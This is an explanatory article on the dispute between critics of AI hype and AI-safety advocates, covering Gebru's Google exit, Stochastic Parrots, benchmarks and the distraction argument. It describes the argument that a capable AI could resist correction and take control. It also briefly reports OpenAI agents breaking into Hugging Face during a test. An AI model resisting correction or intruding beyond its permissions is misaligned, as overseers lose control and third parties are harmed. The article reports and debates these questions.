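# Critics of AI hype and AI extinction warnings, and their quarrel with AI safety advocates

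## Who are the critics and the AI safety advocates, and what do they disagree about?

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety advocates and critics of AI hype are researchers and writers who distrust the companies that build AI but disagree, often bitterly, about what the danger is. The critics, many of whom study fairness and accountability in computing, argue that warnings of human extinction have no sound basis and hide the damage AI systems already do. They also object to AI hype, meaning claims about what AI can do, or soon will do, that go beyond the evidence. Safety advocates argue that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, up to human extinction, and that work to prevent it cannot wait. The two groups have argued publicly since about 2021, often on social media.

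Each group has a research community behind it. AI ethics is the study of bias, labour, surveillance, accountability and power in AI systems now in use, and it focuses on present harms such as wrongful arrests, discrimination, exploited data workers and pollution. AI safety is the study of how to keep increasingly capable AI systems from causing severe harm. The two names are a poor guide to the difference, since a face-matching error that gets the wrong man jailed is a safety failure in any ordinary sense, and whether a company may risk everyone's life is an ethical question. The names reflect which people met at which conferences at least as much as any natural division of the subject.

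### The vocabulary of the dispute

Much of the safety advocates' language comes from philosophy. The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the phrase "existential risk" into use in 2002. It means a risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. A world tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would therefore count even if everyone survived it, but a war that killed a billion people might not if the survivors rebuilt.

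Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical or disputed kind of AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. There is no generally accepted test for it, so people can disagree about whether a given system qualifies. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people in nearly every intellectual task.

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. Much of the funding and many of the people in AI safety have come from it. Longtermism is the view that the welfare of future generations should be a leading moral priority now. Its supporters argue that if a trillion people could live in the future, cutting the chance of extinction by one in a million saves a million lives on average, which is more than most charities could hope to save. Critics find this reasoning alarming because almost any present suffering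 looks small next to a large enough future population. But people can fear AI without accepting this argument, since anyone who expects a catastrophe within thirty years can worry about people who are already alive.

### The people

These are the critics whose names come up most often:

- Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, measured bias in face-analysis software, co-led Google's ethical AI team and founded an independent research institute after leaving the company.
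- Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, argues that language models produce plausible text without understanding it.
- Alex Hanna, a sociologist who became research director at Gebru's institute, wrote *The AI Con* (2025) with Bender.
- Margaret Mitchell, a computer scientist, led Google's ethical AI team with Gebru and later became chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.
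- Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, co-founded the AI Now Institute and writes about surveillance and corporate power.
- Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, coined the acronym TESCREAL with Gebru for seven ideologies that, they say, drive the pursuit of AGI.

On the safety side:

- Nick Bostrom wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), the book that carried the worry to a wide readership.
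- Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher, co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has written about the danger since the early 2000s.
- Nate Soares, the institute's president, wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) with Yudkowsky.
- Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks (the technique behind modern AI), left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the risks.
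- Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist in Montreal and another pioneer of neural networks, chairs the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence by experts from many countries.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky reached their conclusions by abstract argument, long before anything like today's systems existed. Hinton and Bengio reached theirs late in careers spent building the technology, and both have said that progress in language models changed their minds. An objection to one pair's reasoning may therefore not apply to the other's.

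### An example of research on present harms

In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini, then at the MIT Media Lab, and Gebru, then at Microsoft Research, tested whether three commercial products that classified faces in photographs as male or female worked equally well for everyone. The standard collections of test photographs were inadequate for this because most of the people in them were lighter-skinned. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one collection, which a US government agency had released with geographic diversity as an explicit goal, and 86.2% of another. Darker-skinned women were only 4.4% of the faces in one of the two, so a program could get a third of them wrong and lose only about 1.5 percentage points of overall accuracy.

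So Buolamwini and Gebru built their own collection from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They picked countries with many women in parliament and with populations towards opposite ends of the range of skin colour. They sorted faces by skin type instead of race, since racial categories vary between countries and each covers many shades. They used the Fitzpatrick scale, a six-step classification from dermatology, and a dermatologist settled the final labels. They counted types I to III as lighter (53.6% of the set) and types IV to VI as darker (46.4%). Then they scored each product separately on darker women, darker men, lighter women and lighter men.

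The products did worst on darker-skinned women, with error rates of up to 34.7%. The highest error rate for lighter-skinned men was 0.8%. Each figure is the worst of the three products' results for that group, so the two may come from different products, but the gap is large either way. The test conditions were also easy, since the politicians faced the camera in steady light.

People later cited "Gender Shades" for more than it measured. It tested how well products classified faces as male or female, which is a different task from matching a face to a police database. Buolamwini and Gebru warned that someone could be accused after a confident misidentification, but they gave no error rate of their own for wrongful arrests. They also noted that the products' two sex labels leave out transgender people and that the Fitzpatrick skin-type scale is coarse for darker skin. Still, the study shows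 the kind of evidence the critics ask for, because it tested products that were on sale, identified the people they failed, and could be repeated by another team.

### Gebru's departure from Google

Gebru moved from Microsoft to Google. In 2020 she, Bender, Mitchell and others wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper on the risks of large language models, which are AI systems trained on enormous amounts of text. Much of Google's business was coming to depend on these models.

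Gebru described what happened next in an interview with MIT Technology Review on 14 December 2020. About a week before Thanksgiving, Megan Kacholia, a vice-president at Google Research, told her to retract the paper. Gebru spent the holiday writing a six-page answer to whatever objections she could gather, and asked for a conversation. Kacholia replied on the Monday, asking her to confirm she had either withdrawn the paper or removed the Google authors' names. Gebru's job at Google ended on 2 December, and her company account was closed. She learned of it from the people who worked for her.

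Google says Gebru resigned. She had written that she would take her name off the paper if managers met certain conditions, including telling her who had reviewed it, and that otherwise she would work out a date to leave. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's research division, told staff that the company had accepted her resignation. Gebru replied that she had offered to discuss a date but had never given one, and that Google had fired her. The foundation that honoured her in 2026 also says Google fired her, after she refused to retract the paper or remove her name "without certain guarantees", according to BOL News in *Pakistani human rights lawyer wins 'Alternative Nobel' award* (2026).

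The two sides disagree less about the sequence of events than about what to call it. Gebru threatened to resign if Google did not meet her terms, but Google ended her job that same week, before agreeing on a date, which most people would call a dismissal. There is less on record about the quality of the paper. By Gebru's account, Dean criticized it in an email to staff for gaps in the literature it cited. She pointed out that it had 128 citations and that she had sent the draft to many of the people it cited, including some she expected to disagree. She was most offended that people she could not identify had the power to stop a piece of research. Google declined to comment on the interview, so several of the details come only from her.

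By 15 December more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 people elsewhere had signed a petition that called Gebru's removal "unprecedented research censorship". She told MIT Technology Review that the field needed outside oversight of companies and much more research independent of them. The episode helps to explain the suspicion in the critics' later writing. They had watched a company try to stop a paper about the harms of its own product, and two years later they were unwilling to take the same industry's warnings about extinction at face value.

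### DAIR, the award and the book

In December 2021, a year after leaving Google, Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). It is "distributed" because its researchers and collaborators live in different countries, often near the people they study, instead of working together in one corporate laboratory. TIME described two lines of work by Gebru and her colleagues there. One is about the tech industry's dependence on badly paid workers, many of them in poorer countries, whose labour the public seldom sees. The other is about the ideologies of the people trying to build AGI, and includes the work on TESCREAL.

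The German newspaper taz, in *Alternativer Nobelpreis*, described DAIR's aim as a constructive alternative to the centralised, profit-driven way the large companies work. DAIR's staff do not want to abolish AI, and taz credited Gebru with taking the technology seriously without exaggerating what it can do.

That report marked the Right Livelihood Award, which Gebru received on 30 September 2026 together with a Pakistani lawyer, a Georgian legal rights group and a network of women farmers in Southern Africa. The prize dates from 1980, and newspapers often call it the "Alternative Nobel". The Associated Press reported in *Right Livelihood Award honors women taking on autocrats, discrimination and unchecked AI* (2026) that the foundation had chosen among 200 nominations from 72 countries. Right Livelihood's *2026 Announcement* (2026) honours Gebru for "challenging concentrated power in artificial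 intelligence" and pioneering technology rooted in justice. The award is good evidence of her standing among human rights organisations, but it has no bearing on whether she is right about extinction, which the citation does not mention.

Gebru's book, *Deep Unlearning*, which she calls "a memoir & manifesto", is due in the United States on 16 February 2027. The British edition, subtitled *The Rise of AI and the Radicalization of a Tech Idealist*, is due on 2 March. She was already giving interviews about the book in the summer of 2026.

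### What the safety advocates argue

Safety advocates make roughly the following argument, which the critics reject. Several companies say openly that they are trying to build AI that outdoes people at nearly everything, and no known law of nature rules it out. Developers train such a system by adjusting billions of numbers until its outputs score well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and nobody can yet tell from those numbers what the system will pursue in a situation unlike its training. ("Pursue" here means only that the system's behaviour reliably pushes towards some outcome, whether or not it has feelings or consciousness.) That outcome might differ a little from what the developers wanted. Almost any outcome is easier to bring about for a system that stays switched on and controls more money, computers and influence, so a capable system could come to resist correction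 without any malice. Bostrom calls this tendency instrumental convergence. If the system also planned, persuaded and engineered much better than people do, people might lose control of it and have no chance to try again. Safety advocates differ widely on how likely this is, but they agree that even a modest chance of killing everyone would justify far more caution than the world now takes.

Bender and Hanna reject an early premise of the argument for extinction risk. They think today's language models are not a step towards superintelligence and that the talk of AGI is hype. Critics also make three objections that would stand even if the argument were sound. They say that attention to existential risk reduces the attention, money or law-making that present harms receive (the distraction argument), that extinction warnings flatter the companies by making their products seem immensely powerful,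 and that the wish to build AGI grew out of ugly ideas about who deserves a future. Someone could accept one of these charges and reject the rest, because they depend on different kinds of evidence. Experiments can test whether language models can reason, but finding out whether lawmakers neglected discrimination because they were busy with extinction requires looking at what lawmakers did.

### Divisions within each side

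Neither side is uniform. Yudkowsky and Soares think that building superintelligence with present methods would almost certainly kill everyone, and they want a worldwide halt. In late 2024, Hinton put the chance of AI causing human extinction within three decades at 10 to 20 per cent. Other safety advocates work inside AI companies. Yudkowsky regards this as part of the problem, and many critics regard it as proof that AI safety and the industry are one thing. The critics vary too. Bender objects to the term "artificial intelligence" as marketing, while Gebru, a computer scientist by training, wants people to build the technology differently. Whittaker writes more about who owns the models than about what they can do.

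Some people hold both sets of concerns. Bengio helped launch the Montreal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence, which deals with privacy, fairness and democratic control, in 2018, years before he spoke of extinction. The safety report he now chairs covers bias and privacy as well as loss of control over AI.

Some people who dismiss the extinction warnings do not belong with the critics. Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, also thinks the fears are misplaced, but he is enthusiastic about AI and spent years as chief AI scientist at Meta, one of the companies the critics most distrust.

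### Turning points, 2020 to 2026

- December 2020: Gebru leaves Google after the dispute over the *Stochastic Parrots* paper.
- February 2021: Google fires Mitchell.
- March 2021: Bender, Gebru and their co-authors publish the paper.
- December 2021: Gebru founds DAIR.
- November 2022: The AI company OpenAI releases ChatGPT, and language models reach the general public.
- March 2023: An open letter calls for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI, and the *Stochastic Parrots* authors publish a rebuttal.
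- May 2023: Hinton leaves Google, and hundreds of researchers and executives sign a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction.
- November 2023: The British government holds the first international AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park.
- April 2024: Gebru and Torres publish their paper on TESCREAL.
- May 2025: Bender and Hanna publish *The AI Con*.
- September 2025: Yudkowsky and Soares publish *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.
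- September 2026: Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, calls on the industry to pace its most advanced work, and Gebru receives the Right Livelihood Award.

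## Are the critics right that claims about AI's abilities are hype?

Critics of AI hype make three claims: that language models do not understand language, that they cannot do what their makers claim, and that companies overstate what they sell. People often argue about all three at once, but a company can exaggerate a product that works, and a system can work without understanding anything. Results from 2025 and 2026 have seriously weakened the claim that the models cannot do the work. The charge that companies exaggerate has held up much better. Whether the models understand is harder to settle, because the answer depends on a definition from 2020, when a well-known language model could not add three and five.

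### The argument of "Stochastic Parrots"

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), the paper behind the dispute at Google, starts from what a language model is. Developers take a huge collection of text, hide a piece of it, and adjust the model until it gives a high probability to the missing piece. After "She put the kettle on to make some", a good model rates "tea" as likely and "gravel" as very unlikely. To write, the program picks a likely next piece, adds it to the text and repeats. This procedure uses only text, so it gives the model no contact with the things the words refer to, such as kettles.

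Such systems are decades old, but by 2021 they had grown much larger. Google's BERT, from 2019, had 340 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and learned from 16 gigabytes of text. Two years later, Google's Switch-C had 1.57 trillion parameters and learned from 745 gigabytes. Older models usually chose each word based on the previous five or fewer, so their output soon went off topic. The new ones could stay on a topic for paragraphs.

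The next step in the argument is about readers. Nobody gets the meaning of a sentence from the words alone. Readers also guess who wrote it, what that person knows and what they were trying to say, and they do this without noticing. The habit works well as long as a person wrote the sentence. When a program produced it, readers do the same work and supply a mind that isn't there. Bender and colleagues conclude that a language model strings together forms of language according to how they tend to combine, "without any reference to meaning", and they call such a system a stochastic parrot. ("Stochastic" means random, within set probabilities.)

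They give the example of a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested in 2017 after Facebook's software translated his Arabic "good morning" as "attack them" in Hebrew. A clumsy translation might have made someone check, but a fluent one gives no sign that it is wrong.

Much of the paper is about issues other than understanding, including where the training text comes from. The developers of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, collected pages that Reddit users had linked to, and a 2016 survey found that 67% of Reddit's American users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. Filtering can make the imbalance worse. The people who assembled the text for one very large model threw out every page containing any of about 400 words, most of them to do with sex. That removes pornography, but also pages that gay and transgender people wrote for each other. A model trained on such text picks up the prejudices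 in it, and its output can end up in the training text of the next model. The paper's remedy is for developers to collect only as much text as they can document.

Bender and colleagues also object to the environmental harm of training large models. They cite an estimate that one unusually compute-intensive training procedure emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for the average person. That estimate was probably far too high. Patterson and colleagues (2021), a Google team that included Jeff Dean, recalculated it in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* and got about 3 tonnes. The team had better data than outsiders, but also an interest in a low number. Bender and colleagues raise a question of fairness that doesn't depend on the figure. They ask why people in the Maldives, which the sea may cover by 2100, should suffer the environmental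 harm from ever larger English models when nobody builds comparable ones for Dhivehi, their own language.

### The octopus

The argument that text alone cannot teach meaning comes from an earlier paper, *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding). Bender and Koller (2020) imagine two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and connected by a telegraph cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is superb at spotting patterns, and after a while it can predict how B will answer almost anything A sends. Then it cuts the cable and answers in B's place.

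The octopus handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for comments, the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B often said that about similar-looking messages. A is satisfied. Then a bear attacks A, who has only a couple of sticks and urgently asks how to turn them into a weapon. The octopus can't help, because it has no idea what a bear or a stick is.

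Bender and Koller also make the argument formally. They define meaning as a relation M, made up of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is the communicative intent, or what a speaker uses e to get across. Understanding means getting from e to i. Listeners do this with the help of a second relation, C, which pairs each expression with its standing meaning, the part that stays constant across uses. In both relations, one half of each pair lies outside language. The octopus receives only expressions, so it never sees a complete pair, however many expressions it collects. This is why Bender and Koller say that the amount of text makes no difference.

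They tried the idea on GPT-2. When they asked what to do about the bear, the output was to punch the bear with a stick and run to the store. They also had GPT-2 complete the phrase "Three plus five equals" five times. Four completions gave seven, six, ten and five, and one had no number. They wrote that the problem was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM", meaning any system trained only to predict text.

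That prediction failed before the paper was presented at a conference in July 2020. In May, Brown and colleagues at OpenAI had introduced GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. Although GPT-3 was trained only to predict text, it got two-digit addition right every time when its prompt included some worked examples.

The octopus story contains two arguments. The first is that a system which has never seen expressions paired with intents hasn't learned meaning, as Bender and Koller define it. The second is a prediction that this lack must show in the system's behavior. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, describes the second as the view that harder questions would necessarily expose the octopus. GPT-3's arithmetic counts against that prediction but doesn't affect the first argument, which depends on how meaning is defined.

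### "The AI Con" and the attack on the term "AI"

By 2025 the argument had moved from linguistics to business and politics. Bender and Hanna's *The AI Con* opens at a US Senate forum in late 2023, where Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, asked guests for their probability of doom. Bender and Hanna think that was the wrong question because automated systems were already doing harm. They call chatbots "synthetic text extruding machines". Bender said in KQED's *Beyond the AI Hype Machine* that she chose "extruding" because it is a little gross.

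In the same interview she described two habits of speech that feed hype. One, which she calls "citations to the future", is excusing a product's current errors with what it will supposedly do later. Nobody sells a car that gets 35 miles to the gallon by saying that a later one will get 50. The other habit is crediting software with things people did. For example, "AI needs lots of data" leaves out the people who are gathering the data to build a system.

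In her encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) goes further and denies that the term has ever referred to a coherent set of technologies. She traces it to a funding proposal by the computer scientist John McCarthy and three colleagues, who needed one label for a varied set of research problems. People now apply the term to programs that predict protein shapes, play chess, match faces, recommend films and produce text. Bender says these are separate systems built for different purposes, and that the shared name lets sellers use the credibility of one to promote another. For example, a chatbot's fluent conversation makes it easier to believe that another program can identify criminals from their photographs.

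She is right that the makers of the criminal-spotting program can't point to a protein predictor as evidence that their program works. The objection is weaker for language models, because a single model can now translate, summarise, write code and do mathematics. Even the 2021 paper acknowledged that developers could use one model for many tasks with few or no examples. A vague label also doesn't show that the things it covers fail. Antibiotics work, even though the label "medicine" is also applied to homeopathy.

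### Do the models understand?

*On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) points out that Bender and Koller's definition of understanding rules out any system trained only on text, so no experiment could show that such a system understands. It adds that the octopus test has severe drawbacks, much like those of Alan Turing's original test, in which a machine passes if a judge mistakes it for a person. Researchers who want evidence have therefore asked more narrowly whether anything inside a model corresponds to the world the text describes.

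The best-known experiment used the board game Othello. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small model only on lists of moves, without showing it the board or the rules. They could read the position of the pieces from the model's internal activity. When they changed that activity to match a different position, the model began to predict moves that were legal in the new position. It had learned a model of a very small world from strings of symbols alone, which counts against the claim in "Stochastic Parrots" that text from a language model is not grounded in "any model of the world".

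*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) examines a philosophical question these results raise, which is whether a model's internal states can represent the world by sharing its structure. A map can represent a city without any experience of it because the distances between its marks correspond to the distances between streets. Perhaps relations among a model's internal states correspond to relations among coconuts, ropes and bears in a similar way. Some philosophers offer this as an answer to the octopus argument. The answer is incomplete because a pattern can match many things by accident, and something else has to make it a map of one particular city.

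Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, tested the popular version of the claim, that models only repeat surface patterns. They gave models the rules of invented languages that go against the habits of ordinary text, without sample sentences. A model that relied on familiar word patterns would get the translations wrong. They ran four models, one of them both with and without its step-by-step reasoning mode, and collected 50 outputs per rule from each set-up. For every rule, at least one model clearly followed it, and some translations matched the answer key exactly, though the models also kept drifting back towards familiar phrasing. The results are preliminary and cover only some of the 14 rules the team plans to test. The team claims to have shown that some abstraction exists, not that it resembles human understanding, but that is enough to refute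 the popular version of the claim.

It is less clear that this refutes Bender and Koller, who allowed in 2020 that BERT had "probably learned something about meaning", in the way that grammar reflects something about meaning. Bender and Hanna put it more harshly in 2025, writing that models only manipulate the form of language, without understanding or any intent to communicate. Lupyan (2025), in *Large language models have learned to use language*, quotes that line and calls reducing models to parrots "an insult to people's intelligence".

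A bigger problem with applying the octopus argument to the systems of 2026 is that Bender and Koller limited it to models trained only on text. They agreed that a system might learn some meaning from pictures paired with words, or from code that comes with unit tests, which specify what a program should output for a given input. Developers now train models on images and reward them for answers that human raters prefer and for code that runs correctly. In her 2026 article, Bender says that today's chatbots are still fundamentally only manipulating linguistic form, yet she also describes the human ratings. She could reply that ratings teach a model what people like, which isn't the same as what they mean. That reply would be harder to make about code, because the computer runs the program and the result is a fact outside the text.

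This evidence doesn't refute every part of the claim that models don't understand. A chatbot has no body, nothing at stake in a conversation and, as far as anyone can show, no desire to tell anybody anything. If understanding requires those things, no exam score can demonstrate it. But then the claim also doesn't help predict which exams models will pass.

### What the models can do

FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI. The problems in Tier 4, its hardest level, are at or near research difficulty. When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best AI system solved about 5%. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems and then solved the last one that no AI had solved.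 Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that its scores no longer distinguish the best systems.

The two scores come from different sets of problems, so they aren't strictly comparable. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes Epoch's corrections, which addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Even if those errors had made 42% of the original problems impossible to get right, a perfect solver would still have scored 58%, so bad problems can't explain most of the rise. Anyone who excused the 5% score in 2025 by promising better was relying on results that didn't exist yet, though in this case they came fourteen months later.

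Bender objects to such results more generally. In a 2026 article, she says that people infer abilities from scores on finite sets of test questions, and that this inference has no support without a theory of how the system gets its answers. This is a serious point about claims of "reasoning", but it has less force when the output can be checked directly. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A proof that passes is valid whether or not its author understood it, though people must still check that the formal statement matches the intended claim. OpenAI warned that the manuscripts without such proofs could contain errors.

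Benchmarks do go wrong, and the most embarrassing case is SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark that gives a model real bug reports from open-source software and runs tests on its repairs. For years companies quoted their scores on it when they announced new models. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit, which The Decoder covered in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. At least 59.4% of the 138 problems OpenAI examined had tests that rejected correct repairs, and leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems during training. OpenAI had picked problems that models often failed, so the share for the whole benchmark is probably lower. Bad tests lower a score and leaked answers raise it, so scores on this benchmark can't support either the companies' boasts or the critics' dismissals.

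Studies of what people achieve with the models provide better evidence for caution. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience tried tasks like those needed to build a virus. One group could use language models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet. The primary outcome was completing the core steps of the work, which 5.2% of the group with language models did, compared with 6.6% of the other group, which is no meaningful difference. Language models had been scoring very well on written biology tests, so the result is a reason not to infer their usefulness in the laboratory from test scores. It does not show that they are useless there, because the group with language models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, and so few people finished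 that a modest benefit could have gone unnoticed. The trial also used models from mid-2025.

Software shows a similar pattern. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI tools raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). The bottleneck is now probably the other work involved, such as deciding what to build, reviewing the code and finding people who want the product. A 30% rise in releases would be a large gain for most tools, but a company that quotes only the 180% figure exaggerates the benefit.

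The claim that models cannot do impressive intellectual work is therefore no longer tenable for self-contained problems with checkable answers. It is more plausible where success depends on physical work, other people or judgement about what is worth doing. Kirgis and colleagues (2026) explored that boundary in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. AI agents did all the engineering for two unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had posed the questions rejected both results. Two cases are too few to estimate a failure rate, but benchmarks leave out this sort of work.

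### Do companies overstate?

The critics are often right, and showing this doesn't require a theory of meaning. Bender's article lists products that seemed automated but depended on hidden workers. For example, she cites a report that people in India were handling the payment system for Amazon's "Just Walk Out" shops, which let customers leave without visiting a till. Amazon disputed that account. She also cites a survey of documented failures by Raji and colleagues (2022), who found that most research and regulation assumes AI systems work as their sellers say.

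Recent examples are subtler. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it said the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve without instructions. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, published two scores that day in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Astra got 99.9% with memory-management features that OpenAI had designed, and 62.7% in the standard set-up ARC Prize uses to compare companies. OpenAI's claim fits only the first score. But the best score in March had been about 0.5%, so even 62.7% was an enormous advance, and a critic who reported only the exaggeration would also mislead people.

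Companies can also exaggerate how much credit their AI deserves. In September 2026 Anthropic said its model Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. The New York Times then reported, in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), that a group in Copenhagen had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. This resembles Bender's complaint that talk of what "AI" did leaves out the people involved. Bender and Hanna also count warnings of doom as hype, but evidence that companies exaggerate their products doesn't settle whether those warnings are wrong.

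### Does the danger depend on understanding?

Whether AI systems understand anything mostly doesn't matter to the safety advocates' argument. A chess program can checkmate a human player without knowing what a king is, and a program that can break into a hospital's computers is just as dangerous if it understands nothing about hospitals. So even if the parrot argument is right about meaning, it cannot show by itself that the extinction warnings are unfounded. It would have to show that systems without understanding will always lack dangerous abilities, and language models' success at arithmetic refuted that part of the octopus argument.

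The critics' 2021 warning depends on AI's abilities being exaggerated. They feared that people would trust fluent text that nobody took responsibility for. Bender recently gave the example of Albania, where the prime minister announced in September 2025 that a chatbot named Diella would count as a cabinet minister and decide public tenders. If officials act on what such a system produces, the danger is greater when it does its job badly.

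Both sides also have reason to care about "understanding" in a looser sense, which is whether a system gets answers right for reasons that will still hold when conditions change. BERT once did surprisingly well on a test of reasoning about arguments. Then two researchers, Niven and Kao, added altered questions that removed a giveaway pattern in the wording, and its score fell to chance. Bender and Koller report this as a caution against trusting scores. A system with that weakness is more likely to cause an accident and less likely to carry out a long plan against human opposition. Experiments are needed to find out how much of the weakness remains in the newest models, and that question would be more useful to argue about than the word "parrot".

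Some writers think the word "parrot" has begun to do harm. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) argues that people who picture a parrot may underrate the models, take fewer precautions and see less need for regulation. This is so far a guess about how the public reacts, but if it is right, the word works against Bender and Gebru's aim of holding companies to account. *Stop saying LLM* (2025) agrees with the critics that models lack human understanding, and says regulators should ask instead whose views the models reproduce and whose they suppress. "Stochastic Parrots" also raised that question, in its least quoted part.

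A critic can reject the extinction warnings and still think the technology is formidable. Jerry Kaplan, who earned one of the first doctorates in AI in 1979 and now teaches at Stanford, calls fears of a machine uprising "complete and absolute nonsense". In *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan* (Lehmann, 2026), he compares chatbots to a dog that can bark but can't bite. He thinks agents are different because they can take actions on a computer as well as produce text, and he worries about cybersecurity and who is liable when agents do damage.

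### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton computer scientists well known for debunking AI products that don't work, have developed the fullest version of a scepticism that accepts AI's real capabilities. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) treats AI as something like electricity or the internet, "normal" technologies that nonetheless changed the world. They think AI will change the world too, but not suddenly, and they reject the idea that it is best thought of as a new species whose arrival humanity must survive.

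Narayanan and Kapoor mainly argue that AI will take time to change how people work, however fast the research goes. New methods have to be turned into usable products, people have to adopt them, and organisations have to rearrange themselves around them. Factory owners took decades to get much benefit from electric motors, because they first had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked in them. In medicine and other fields where mistakes can kill, regulators and cautious managers slow adoption further. Narayanan and Kapoor also distrust exam results as a measure of AI's abilities, since a lawyer's job doesn't consist of answering bar exam questions. They expect many people's work to shift towards supervising AI, and they would rather governments made society better at absorbing shocks than restricted who may build powerful models.

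A jump from 5% to 97.6% on a mathematics test does little to weaken this position, which never included a claim that the models would fail. Someone who holds it would expect both the gap between code written and software released and the slow spread of AI through American business. The share of firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026).

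Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests, but that forecast now looks less secure. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI beat champion debaters and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Giving to charity isn't obviously against anyone's interests, so the prediction has not strictly failed.

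Safety advocates' more basic objection is that slow adoption protects people only from dangers that arise through adoption. A system can do damage while it is still inside the company that made it, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face during a test in July 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that ordinary security work should contain such failures, as it does with other hazardous technology. Their main disagreement with safety advocates is over whether security work can keep up with systems that improve this quickly, which neither a theory of meaning nor a benchmark score will settle.

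## Does talk of extinction take attention away from present harms?

The distraction argument doesn't depend on how capable AI is. Even if a company were building a machine that might kill everyone, talk of it could draw attention away from wrongful arrests and exploited data workers. The argument concerns how people direct their worry, time and money, so researchers can test it, though few have. Three large survey experiments count against the idea that extinction warnings make the public care less about present harms. There is much less evidence on money and law-making, where the argument is more plausible.

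### What the argument claims

In June 2023, a few weeks after hundreds of researchers and executives signed the statement on extinction, the journal Nature ran an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". At a digital rights conference the same month, Gebru called the warnings a diversion, according to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025).

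Critics were still making much the same complaint in 2026, that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI already does. The science writer Philip Ball made it in the title of *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026). Jacobin published *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) ten days later. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who has long doubted language models, wrote *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) in response to Jacob Coxon, a former OpenAI and Anthropic employee who had warned on television that humanity might not be here in five years. Marcus argued that AI already causes harm and that constant talk of the end of the world has made the situation worse.

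Writers often mix the distraction argument with two other charges, that the warnings are false and that companies spread them on purpose. The distraction argument itself holds that present harms would have received more attention or other resources if people had talked less about extinction. Showing that present harms get too little doesn't prove this, because they might have got too little anyway.

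Taking attention away from one problem can be justified by a more serious one, as when a house fire distracts from a leaking tap. Proof that extinction warnings divert attention from present harms would therefore count against the warnings only if the risk of extinction were small, or if the diversion were out of proportion to it. The two sides' underlying disagreement is about the size of that risk.

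At least four things could go to extinction instead of present harms, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

| Resource | What would support the argument | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Public concern | People worry less about bias or job losses after hearing about extinction | Their worry stays the same or rises |
| News coverage | Editors drop stories about present harms when extinction is in the news | Extinction stories lead editors to run more stories about present harms |
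| Money and researchers' time | Funders and researchers leave present harms for extinction | The money and people come from somewhere else |
| Law-making | Legislators drop or delay bills on present harms to deal with extinction | They pass bills on present harms at least as readily as before |

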